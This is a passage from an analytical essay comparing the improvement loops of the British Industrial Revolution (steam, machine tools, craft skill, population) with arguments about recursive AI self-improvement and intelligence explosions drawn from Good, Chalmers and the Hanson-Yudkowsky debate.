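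This complicates Davidson's explanation, in which the loop accelerated growth until falling births broke it. If β was already 3 in 1700, something else caused the acceleration, perhaps the better rewards for inventors in Jones's 2001 model, and the levelling-off needs another explanation too. One possible explanation is Hansen and Prescott's model, in which growth rises while workers move from farms to factories and then becomes steady.

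### Why nothing took the place of births

Output still paid for machines, schools and laboratories after 1880, but none of these grows without limit in the way that population had. Davidson finds that reinvesting in machines alone cannot sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less than the last when the number of workers and the level of technology are fixed. The share of people working in research cannot rise above 100%.

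Schooling looks more promising, because better researchers might make up for fewer of them. Jones objects that each generation has to start learning from nothing. If each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5 per cent, twenty years of education raise every generation's productivity by the same amount. For skills to grow forever at a steady rate, a child whose parents had twice as much education as another child's parents would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

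People produce more people in proportion to their number. Jones compares them with bacteria, which can double every twenty minutes while food lasts. The loop between people and ideas may or may not have been strong enough to make growth accelerate, but it could run only as long as parents responded to higher incomes by having more children. In the industrial countries they stopped doing so in the late nineteenth century, which ended the loop there, even though people kept inventing.

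## How coal, machines and knowledge fed one another

Births were only one way the economy could feed its own growth. Historians have also described improvement loops within British industry, in which products helped people make more or better products of the same kind. Steam engines drained the coal mines that supplied their fuel, machines cut parts for better machines, and craftsmen and scientists corrected each other's ideas. Each loop took decades to complete one cycle and needed something it did not produce.

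### Coal and steam

Water seeps into deep mines, and before Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, mine owners had to pump it out with horses or waterwheels. His engine did the same work by burning coal. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam and left a near-vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a heavy beam, and the other end worked the pump.

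A 1727 steam engine burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (Allen, 2010, *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*). Few businesses could afford that, but collieries had heaps of small coal that nobody would buy. The engineer John Theophilus Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that coal works generally used the engine for this reason. Once engines had pumped out the water, miners could dig deeper, and owners who ran engines had a reason to improve them.

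The table shows how far the improvements went. The figures for 1727 and 1847 are from Allen, the second and third are from Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), and the rest are from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003).

| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine, 1727 | 44 |
| Newcomen engines after many small changes by their operators | 30 |
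| John Smeaton's version, 1769–72 | 17.6 |
| Watt's engine, from the 1770s | 12.5 |
| High-pressure engines, mid-nineteenth century | 5 |
| Best pumping engines, 1847 | 3 |
| Very high-pressure engines, early twentieth century | 2 |

Smeaton kept Newcomen's design and improved the engine by adjusting each part, while Watt changed the design itself. In a Newcomen engine, a jet of cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so reheating the metal used up much of the next charge of steam. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot.

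Engineers at the time measured "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that Smeaton found an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769, and that seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.57 million in 1793. A bushel weighed roughly 84 to 94 pounds, depending on the place, and a horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so the Newcastle engines burned 30 to 33 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and the Cornish engines 8.5 to 9.5 pounds. The Newcastle figure agrees with the table. The Cornish figure is lower than Crafts's figure for Watt, probably because Cornish mine owners took more care over fuel than most.

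They had good reason to, because Cornwall has no coal. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged their Cornish customers according to how much the new engines outperformed the old ones. The agreed standard for an old engine was a duty of 7.04 million, and the miners later complained that this ignored Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50 per cent. Arthur Woolf, who pioneered high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century, also worked on them in Cornwall. Much of the progress in saving fuel therefore took place where coal was expensive, although the engine began where it was almost free.

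Fuel use halved about every 31 years between 1727 and 1847. It halved about every 34 years up to Smeaton and every 29 years after him. The loop produced steady improvement of about 2 per cent a year, with little sign of acceleration even though far more engineers were working on far more engines. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the rapid doubling of transistors on computer chips.

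The weakest link in the loop is the one from engines to cheaper coal. Coal already supplied half of England's energy before the first engine ran, and in 1760 all the steam engines in Britain together produced only about 5,000 horsepower. Engines probably did more to keep coal cheap as miners exhausted the shallow seams than to make it cheaper. Engines later cut the cost of transporting coal, which had made it much more expensive in London than in Newcastle. George Stephenson, Richard Trevithick and others who put steam engines on rails had started out in mining. But the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened 118 years after Newcomen's first engine.

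### Why the machines paid in Britain

Robert Allen argues that this began in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap. Around 1700, a labourer in London or Amsterdam earned about four times what a family needed for a bare subsistence diet, mostly boiled oats or other grain, while one in Delhi or Beijing earned barely enough. At the time, energy cost less in Newcastle than in any other city Allen compared. He attributes both the high wages and the cheap coal to trade. Foreign trade made London grow from 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800, which kept wages up, and the growing city pushed up the price of firewood until people switched to coal.

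A machine that costs 70 shillings a year to own and saves 100 days of work is worth buying where wages are a shilling a day, because it saves 100 shillings. Where wages are half that, it saves only 50 shillings and isn't worth buying. Allen thinks this kind of difference in wages explains why the spinning jenny spread much more widely in Britain than in France. Britain had over 20,000 jennies in 1787, and France had about 900 in 1790, most of them in large factories with state support.

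In his account, the second stage of invention removed Britain's advantage. British engineers kept improving the machines in ways that saved every input, including those that were cheap in Britain. If the cost of the machine in the example falls to 40 shillings a year, it becomes profitable at the lower wage too. Once a steam engine burned just 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the price of coal hardly mattered, and the engine was worth having almost anywhere. Other countries began with these improved machines, which helps explain why they could industrialise quickly once they started.

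Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, use the 41 counties of England to test the argument that high wages encouraged mechanisation. If the argument were right, mechanisation should have started in the high-wage south. Instead, cotton and wool mills spread through the low-wage north, and the southern textile trades declined. In the paper's estimates, a county where wages had been 1 per cent lower in the 1760s had about 6 per cent more of its men working in textiles in 1831, and a 1 per cent larger supply of skilled mechanics went with about 2 per cent more. Wages, skilled mechanics and access to markets together account for 70 per cent of the variation between counties, while distance from coal made no difference.

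Kelly and colleagues measure skill by the number of men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census who were mechanics or toolmakers, sorted by county of birth. Most of these men had been apprentices in the 1790s, when the new mills may already have been attracting or training them. The study therefore also uses the price of a watchmaker's apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before the mills, and gets the same result.

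Comparing English counties cannot settle why England industrialised before France. But Kelly and colleagues also argue that French workers were no cheaper once their lower daily output is counted, and that skilled men were cheaper in England. Allen is convincing about Newcomen's engine, which paid only where coal was nearly free, but less so about textiles, because the high-wage counties missed out on the industry's growth and most mills ran on water power.

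### Why steam added so little before 1830

Crafts estimates how much steam raised output per worker by multiplying steam engines' share of national income by the growth in steam power per worker, then adding the savings from cheaper steam power. From 1800 to 1830, steam engines' share of national income was about 0.4 per cent, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Steam therefore added about 0.02 per cent a year (0.004 × 3.9), which would have raised output per worker by only 0.6 per cent over the thirty years. He assumes no savings from cheaper power in this period, but a somewhat higher figure would not change his conclusions. The table gives his estimates in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

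| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam made its largest contribution to growth about a century after Watt's patent, and most of that came from railways. For comparison, computers, software and telecoms equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, before the internet boom.

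Competition from water power explains much of the delay in adopting steam. In 1800 British waterwheels supplied 120,000 horsepower and steam engines 35,000, and steam did not catch up until around 1830. Water power needed no fuel, and according to Kelly and colleagues it cost about a quarter as much per horsepower to install. Early steam engines also ran unevenly, which broke threads in spinning. Cotton makers turned to steam in the early nineteenth century, when engines ran more smoothly and good river sites were running out.

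Steam power stopped getting cheaper for a generation. The cost of one horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill was about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. More efficient engines were already working in Cornwall, but they needed high pressure, and the boilers of the time were so poor that their owners sealed the leaks with oatmeal or dung. High-pressure engines began to pay in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Mills near a coalfield also had less reason than Cornish mines to buy an engine that saved coal.

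Crafts notes that his method measures only steam's direct contribution to growth. It does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because people would have invested in something else. Steam may also have prompted inventions elsewhere, though he finds little sign of this before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for hand or water power. More importantly, his estimates cover steam engines but not coal's other uses. Iron founders, glassmakers and brewers burned coal for heat, and coal also supplied energy that had previously come from land. Coal could therefore have contributed a lot to growth before 1830 even though steam contributed very little.

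### Machines that made machines

Watt patented his condenser in 1769 but could not get a good engine out of it for several years, because nobody could make him a round enough cylinder. If steam leaked past the piston, the new design lost its advantage. Also in 1769, Smeaton built a boring mill for the Carron ironworks in Scotland, but Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, describes the mill as unsatisfactory.

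John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in Wales, solved the problem around 1775. He ran a heavy bar through the cylinder and supported it in bearings so that it could not sag. Water power turned the bar while a cutting head moved along it, so the hole came out about as straight as the bar. Watt wrote that Wilkinson could bore a cylinder six feet across to within the thickness of a thin sixpence. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, a catalogue entry for what may be a part of the original machine, ranks the machine among the most important in the history of both machine tools and engines.

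In 1776 one of the first two commercial Watt engines went to one of Wilkinson's ironworks in Shropshire, where it blew air into the furnace. Better iron tools had made a better engine possible, and almost immediately the engine helped to make more iron. But the idea of a boring mill came from outside this loop. Gunfounders had used water-powered mills to bore cannon since about 1540, according to History Today's *The Development of Machine Tools*.

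Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, built his screw-cutting lathe in 1797. On an ordinary lathe the workman held the cutting tool against the spinning metal, so the result depended on how steady his hands were. Maudslay fixed the tool in a sliding carriage and drove the carriage with a long screw geared to the lathe. The lathe copied any errors in the long screw into the screws it cut, so someone had to measure and correct the long screw before the lathe could make better ones.

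Others had these ideas before Maudslay. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder in France around 1750, and another Frenchman, Senot, made a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay's. Neither led to much in France. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of skilled metalworkers. The lack of a large cotton industry needing thousands of identical parts probably contributed too.

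Before 1817, builders made machine parts out of wood wherever they could, because flat iron plates were expensive. That year Richard Roberts, who had worked for Maudslay, built a planing machine in Manchester that made the plates affordable. Manchester became a world centre of machine-tool building during the 1820s because its mills needed so many iron parts, and its firms went on to build locomotives.

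The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963) used mainly American evidence to explain, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, how making machine tools became an industry of its own. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2009) applied his account to Britain in *'Glorious Times'*. At first, the people who used machines also made them. As demand grew, some workshops specialised in making machines for others, and later a few specialised in the tools that machine makers needed. These specialists could find enough customers only because different industries had the same problems. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles all needed accurately cut metal, so a tool designed for one could be used for another. Colonel Albert Pope made his first American bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory, and locomotive builders later used lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle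 hubs.

Rosenberg called this technological convergence, in which a solution paid for by one industry improved the tools of others, whose demands then led to further solutions. A. E. Musson, a historian of British engineering, accepted the general account of how the industry developed but objected that Rosenberg and others had overrated America's lead. He thought Britain was ahead in steam engines, locomotives, textile machinery and machine tools until at least the 1860s.

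The machine-making loop ran faster than the others, with about twenty years between Wilkinson's mill and Maudslay's lathe, and about twenty more before Roberts's planing machine. But it was small. In 1851 mechanical engineering employed only 3.2 per cent of British manufacturing workers, and two-thirds of its 677 firms had fewer than ten men, though its workforce had grown by more than 9 per cent a year since 1841, faster than that of any other industry. In *Capital*, Karl Marx dated the regular use of machines to make machine tools to about 1850. The Industrial Revolution, as historians usually define it, was over by then, so the loop probably contributed more to Victorian growth than to earlier growth.

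### Science and craft

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes knowledge of how nature behaves from knowledge of how to make things. Craftsmen who know only how to make things can improve a technique by trial and error, but they eventually run out of ideas because they cannot tell which changes are worth trying. Scientists without practical knowledge may never find out that they are wrong. In Mokyr's account, growth lasted after the eighteenth century because the two groups talked to each other and could learn from each other's failures.

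The steam engine drew on science and later contributed to it. Galileo noticed that suction pumps in mines would not lift water more than about thirty feet and suspected that the air had weight. His assistant Evangelista Torricelli weighed it with a mercury barometer in the 1640s. Otto von Guericke showed that the atmosphere could push a piston and lift a load, and Denis Papin found that condensing steam could create the vacuum this needed. Newcomen's engine used the same principle to drain mines, about seventy years after Torricelli's experiment. Physicists took about twice as long to learn from the engine. Engineers built and improved engines for more than a century before physicists worked out, around 1850, why high pressure saved fuel. After that, according to Crafts, engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines.

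Clocks are Allen's other example. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch scientist, made the first pendulum clock in 1656 and later improved the watch, hoping to help sailors find longitude. Demand for his clocks and watches led toolmakers to build machines for cutting small, accurate gears. By the eighteenth century south Lancashire had a large trade in watch parts, and Richard Arkwright hired clockmakers there for five years to help design his spinning frame. In 1799 the insurers of one textile mill valued its "clockmaker's work", meaning the spinning machinery, at £950, and its wheels and shafts at £350.

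Kelly and colleagues think that Britain's advantage lay in its skilled craftsmen. Newcomen could not get the valves of his engine right until he worked near Birmingham, where he found skilled metalworkers. France had better theorists of machinery, including the mathematician Jean-Charles Borda, whose 1767 work on waterwheels was fundamental. But French makers could not produce steel as good as Sheffield's, despite repeated government support. Part of the skill was keeping a coal furnace at an even heat for days. The method varied with the local coal, and nobody could write it down.

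This supply of skill took a long time to build up. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) traces the training of wrights, the craftsmen who built mills and wheels, back to the Middle Ages. The economists Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr studied 759 mechanics and engineers of the Industrial Revolution and found that most had learned their trade as apprentices, and that formal schooling played only a minor part. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent, and many published their work. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that producers with a new method can share improvements without giving away their profits while most producers still use the old method, because those producers keep the price up.

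New industries in turn trained more mechanics, as the Manchester toolmakers did. A boy apprenticed in the 1790s learned from a master who had trained a generation earlier, so each round of this loop took perhaps twenty to thirty years. The growing number of mechanics does not show whether the loop also made inventors better at inventing.

### Invention as recombination

Some economists doubt that the Industrial Revolution needed anything special about Britain. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) treats invention as tinkering, in which people change an existing good or combine several. The aeroplane, for example, combined a glider with an internal combustion engine. If each combination has the same small chance of success, invention speeds up by itself because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods.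 Ten goods can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950.

With pairs alone, the rate at which new goods appear is roughly proportional to the square of the number of goods. That is the hyperbolic equation, dY/dt = aY², with goods in place of output. Koppl and colleagues also allow groups of three and four:

new goods per period = P × (M/36 + pairs/144 + triples/324 + fours/576)

Here M is the number of goods and P, about 0.0006, sets how often a combination works. With 50 goods, combinations of four account for 85 per cent of new goods. The number of goods stays almost flat for a long time and then grows explosively. At first, population growth absorbs the gains, as Malthus described. Later, output grows faster than population and incomes rise. When they add the equation to a standard growth model, it reproduces world output from the year 1 to 2015 fairly well. They conclude that the takeoff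 was bound to happen sometime, but that it happened in eighteenth-century England largely by accident.

The model fits Newcomen's engine, which was a new combination of piston, boiler and pump. But it explains why a takeoff happened better than it explains when or where. Koppl and colleagues choose P to fit the data, and the waiting time is inversely proportional to P. If a takeoff came 1,800 years after the start, a P 10 per cent lower would have delayed it by 200 years. They accept that P falls when rulers seize the gains from invention, as officials did in medieval China. If so, P can differ between countries, and the causes that the model was meant to replace are needed again to explain which country took off first.

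Starting from 50 goods, the model's printed values lead to an explosion after about 60 periods. A takeoff around 1800 would therefore require periods of about thirty years, unless one of the values is a misprint. Koppl and colleagues also take population from the historical record instead of explaining it, and they acknowledge that the model does not explain why births later fell.

A more basic objection is that somebody has to try the combinations, yet the model keeps the chance of success constant regardless of how many tinkerers there are or how skilled they are. A hundred goods make about 3.9 million groups of four, and eighteenth-century Britain had far too few mechanics to try more than a small fraction of them. The economist Martin Weitzman, who modelled invention as recombination in 1998, concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to develop promising ideas,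 not by the supply of ideas. Watt's engine, for example, was a workable idea for six years before Wilkinson could bore a cylinder for it.

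## What makes an improvement loop recursive

The loops that tied British mines, workshops and craftsmen together are examples of what Hanson calls tool cycles. People use one kind of tool to improve a second, and eventually use the second to improve the first. He thinks such cycles have always contributed to growth, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three have ever changed the world economy's growth rate much. An intelligence explosion would be a narrower kind of loop, and forecasters disagree about what sets it apart. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

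### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
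2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so intelligence would "explode" and leave people far behind.

The machine could improve on itself because people designed it and it is better at design than they are, though Good does not spell this out. The explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" happen, is harder to justify, because the improvements could become smaller and smaller even if every machine in the series designed a better one.

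In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates Good's argument and identifies the missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Suppose people have an ability of 100 and can at best design a machine with an ability of 110. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one of 121, which can design one of 133, and the twenty-fifth machine is more than ten times as able as the people who designed the first. Now suppose that a designer who is 10 per cent better produces designs that are only 5 per cent better. The second machine then reaches 115.5 and the third about 118, and no later machine ever passes 122. Each machine still improves on the last, but the gains shrink too quickly for an explosion.

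Chalmers thinks rejecting the thesis may be the most promising way to resist Good's argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a journal's special issue focused on it.

The thesis concerns intelligence rather than economic output. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the idea, likewise treats the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity that is supposed to accelerate. Economic growth could speed up enormously without any acceleration in intelligence. Hanson has modelled an economy in which people run copies of human brains as software, and its output doubles within months, although the model includes no mind cleverer than the people alive today. The thesis also sets no timescale. If each new machine took a century to design, even proportionate improvement would look like stagnation to anyone living through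 it.

### What is improved and what does the improving

Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is what a process improves, from the meta level, which is what does the improving. In evolution, plants and animals are on the object level and natural selection is on the meta level. Animals became much more complex over hundreds of millions of years, while mutation and selection kept working in much the same way. Rare exceptions, such as the start of sexual reproduction, changed how selection itself worked.

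In human history, engines, bridges and physics are on the object level and the brain is on the meta level. What people know and make has changed almost beyond recognition in the past ten thousand years, but the brain has stayed roughly the same. Science falls somewhere in between, because it is a human product that makes people better at finding things out. Yudkowsky therefore divides the two levels further, into five:

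| Level | What it covers | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | What builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The mind's own workings | Seeing, remembering, having ideas |
| Metaknowledge | How to find things out | Science, mathematics |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object | Particular problems | Building a bridge |

A change at any level affects everything below it. People have made great progress on the bottom three levels but have hardly touched the top two.

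Yudkowsky imagines asking a machine that understands its own code to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the machine's own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the better one. The solution to a seemingly ordinary object-level problem then improves the machine that produced it, which Yudkowsky calls recursion.

He uses a bond to explain what recursion does to growth. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year gets a little more money every year, but the extra never grows. Someone who puts the $500 into more bonds earns compound interest. In mathematical terms, a process that produces F(t) after a time t, whatever it has produced so far, becomes one whose speed depends on what it has already produced:

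y = F(t) becomes dy/dt = F(y)

Yudkowsky assumes that computer chips double in speed every 18 months of the engineers' working time. If the engineers were themselves software running on the latest chips, the second doubling would take nine calendar months, the third four and a half, and all the doublings would fit into three years. This is hyperbolic growth again, and Yudkowsky notes that physical limits would stop it. But recursion alone does not guarantee acceleration, because if F levels off, so does the recursive version.

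Tim Tyler, a commenter on the debate, argued that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky replied by asking what would happen if only the engineers' computers changed. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to about 19 with computers ten years older, and fall to about 17 with computers from ten years in the future. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and could not know, so the figures are weak evidence about chips, but asking the same question about any product is a good way to measure how strongly it speeds up its own improvement.

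### How much improvement each improvement brings

The strength of a loop depends on its return on reinvestment, k, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky borrowed the idea from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another.

His example of a low k is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Programmers can write one in the language it compiles and run it on itself, but this normally helps only once, because the faster compiler finds exactly the same speed-ups as before.

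A compiler that usually runs out of time before it has tried everything does slightly better. Suppose its first pass makes it 20 per cent faster. It can then try 20 per cent more in the same time, so the second pass raises the gain to 24 per cent, the third raises it to 24.8, and later passes bring it ever closer to 25. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. If k stays the same and is below one, the total is

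total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k)

which in this case is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 per cent.

The table shows what happens to a first gain of 1 at different values of k.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | About 138,000 | No limit |

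After ten rounds, a loop with a k of 0.99 looks almost the same as one with a k of 1.01, although only the first will eventually stop. A short record of growth is therefore not enough to tell them apart.

In the first nuclear reactor, physicists saw what happens when a loop's k passes 1. In December 1942 a team under Enrico Fermi built a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago, with rods of neutron-absorbing cadmium to hold the reaction back. Each time Fermi had the last rod pulled out a little further, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Finally he ordered it out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the number would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold. The pile's k was then 1.0006. With a k of 0.9994, it would have multiplied any neutrons put into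 it about 1,700 times and then levelled off.

The pile also shows why k alone doesn't predict speed. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared some time after an atom split, from the breakdown of its fragments. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calculates that if k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did.

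Yudkowsky uses the pile to sort possible futures by their value of k, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. If k is well below one, even machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would soon run out of useful improvements. If it is just above one, growth would be roughly exponential, as the world economy's has been, and machines would gradually take over more of the work. He would expect an explosion only if k were well above one and returns were quick. For a mind, k could only be an average over very different discoveries, because each improvement to a program has to be a new one, whereas every neutron does the same thing. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of uranium would make the pile critical, but nobody understands thinking well enough to do that for a mind.

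EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, is the nearest thing in the debate to a real test. It followed rules of thumb for finding good designs, and it had rules for inventing and changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. From a rule to investigate extreme cases, for example, it derived one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before, and Lenat also used it to design circuits. According to Lenat, most of the thinking behind the project went into finding a way to write the rules so that they could change themselves without breaking.

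Yet EURISKO's improvements ran out, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thinks the program changed its rules too blindly, without the general understanding that lets a person solve a whole class of problems at once. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation quite plausible. That explanation was also Lenat's reason for moving on to Cyc, a project to give computers a large stock of everyday knowledge. Whichever explanation is right, EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite the rules it uses to improve itself and still have a k below one.

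Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing computers. His team built tools, used them to build better ones, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked text. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why a small group of AI programs should be able to pull ahead of everyone else when such a team could not. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

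Yudkowsky argued that the mouse was not recursive enough. If Engelbart expected better writing tools to make people 20 per cent more productive, but typing was only a tenth as much of the work as he assumed, the real gain would be 2 per cent, because the tools don't help the part of the brain that comes up with good sentences. The loop was also small. If a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and buys its chips and electricity from outside, becoming 50 per cent more productive improves its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

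Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive, and Hanson asked whether he really believed this, even for making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is the part of the improvement that goes into making further tools, and that most office work does not make tools. The distinction is sensible, but he made up the percentages to illustrate it, and neither of them had measured k for Engelbart's team. The team's fate is consistent with a k below one, but also with the loss of its funding.

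### Whether the word belongs only to minds

Hanson raised the more general objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about recursion. He wrote that many important innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition makes it easier to improve everything else. Writing and the scientific method could both be examples. He asked why only changes to the design of minds should count as recursive. He also noted that such innovations can in principle speed up growth, but that changes in the growth rate have been very rare.

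Yudkowsky gave his main reply six days later. He argued that inventing farming and using the surplus to feed full-time inventors is different from a program rewriting its own code, and that people must accept this distinction before they can judge whether the two would have similar effects. He also thought that people underrate the brain because they cannot watch it work. He suggested that people have to look at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the machinery of thought varies. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a person does in one.

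He argued that human knowledge and output had grown exponentially or somewhat faster while brains stayed roughly the same. If brains also improved, he thought, progress should either stop almost at once or explode, because steady growth at a human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

Hanson answered that people can describe any new development either as completely new or as another example of something familiar. He thought the issue was which description helps more with prediction, and said that one source of growth had opened up others before. When they returned to the word "recursive" a few days later, Hanson thought it could mean either that growth accelerates or that several things help each other to grow. If it means acceleration, nobody can know in advance whether a given AI would be recursive, and if it means mutual help, a loop can be recursive without accelerating.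 Yudkowsky said he meant neither, and described recursion as the difference between a system whose progress depends strongly on its own output and a version of that system whose progress does not. Hanson replied that he still did not know how strong the dependence had to be, and that Yudkowsky's equations left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

Hanson's complaint about strength is fair, because Yudkowsky's distinction is one of degree and he never gave a number for where it begins. But a separate term for changes to the mind is useful for asking whether a historical loop included them. Hanson's usage would give the potter's wheel and a better brain the same name, so that question could hardly come up.

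The claim that a mind improving itself must either stop or explode is less convincing, because Jones's equation for ideas allows a third outcome. With a constant number of researchers, technology improves ever more slowly as ideas become harder to find, but it never stops improving. If better technology also made the researchers cleverer, that would offset some of the growing difficulty, but growth would accelerate only if their extra ability more than made up for it. Yudkowsky is right that steady percentage growth needs an exact balance, but slowing growth does not, and it can last for centuries.

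### Five tests

Five questions separate an ordinary loop of tools from an intelligence explosion:

1. Does the output feed back into the process that made it?
2. Does it improve the thinking capacity that drives the process, or only its tools and materials?
3. Does the loop run without an outside ingredient, such as human labour or births?
4. Is k above one?
5. How long does one cycle take?

Any process whose output feeds back into it is an improvement loop. If the output also improves the thinking capacity that drives the process, the loop is recursive intelligence improvement. For an intelligence explosion, the loop must also run without an outside ingredient, have a k above one and complete each cycle quickly.

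Thinking capacity here means how well and how fast each mind works, not how many minds there are or what they know. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, but no individual thinks better as a result. Yudkowsky treats faster minds as a weaker case than better-designed ones, since a chimpanzee given a hundred years could not do what a person does in 95.

An outside ingredient matters because the loop does not improve it. If people do half the work and their pace stays the same, doing the other half infinitely fast would only double the speed of the whole. The supply of the ingredient can also change for reasons unrelated to the loop. The k of a loop that depends on it may stay above one for centuries and then fall below one just because the supply changed.

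The table applies the first four questions to the examples from the debate and to Fermi's pile. Cycle length makes little difference to the other three examples, because their improvements ran out.

| | Output feeds back | Improves its own thinking | No outside ingredient | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising compiler | Yes | Only its speed | Yes, once it is running | 0.2 |
| EURISKO | Yes | Yes | No, Lenat weeded its rules | Below 1 |
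| Engelbart's team | Yes | Hardly, mostly its tools | No, it needed outside engineers and chips | Probably below 1 |
| Fermi's pile | Yes | No, it has none | Yes, while the uranium lasts | 1.0006 |

None of the four passes every test, and Fermi's pile, the only one that kept growing, has no intelligence to improve.

The length of each round determines whether a loop that passes the other tests produces a fast takeoff. If each round makes a mind 10 per cent better, about 24 rounds make it ten times better. At 25 years per round, about the time a British craftsman needed to learn a trade and train a successor, that would take six centuries. At one month per round it would take two years, and at one week per round less than six months.

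## Whether the Industrial Revolution was a recursive loop of improving intelligence

The Industrial Revolution was an improvement loop, because its products helped people make more and better products, but it was not an intelligence explosion, because each cycle took decades and relied on a growing supply of people. Whether it was recursive intelligence improvement, the category between those two, depends on the second of the five tests, which is whether a loop improves the thinking that drives it. British brains probably worked much the same way in 1850 as in 1750, but British society had become far better at inventing. Most disagreement about the label is about which of these two facts matters.

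### Four loops and five tests

The table applies the tests to the loops in British industry and population. As before, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces.

| Loop | Feeds back? | Improves its own thinking? | Runs without an outside ingredient? | k above one? | One cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steam | Yes, but weakly before 1830 | No | No, it needed engineers and ironworkers | Probably not by itself | Decades |
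| Machine tools | Yes | No | No, it needed mechanics and customers | Unclear | About 20 years |
| Science, craft and skill | Yes | Disputed | No, it needed ever more trained people | Doubtful without more people | 20 to 30 years |
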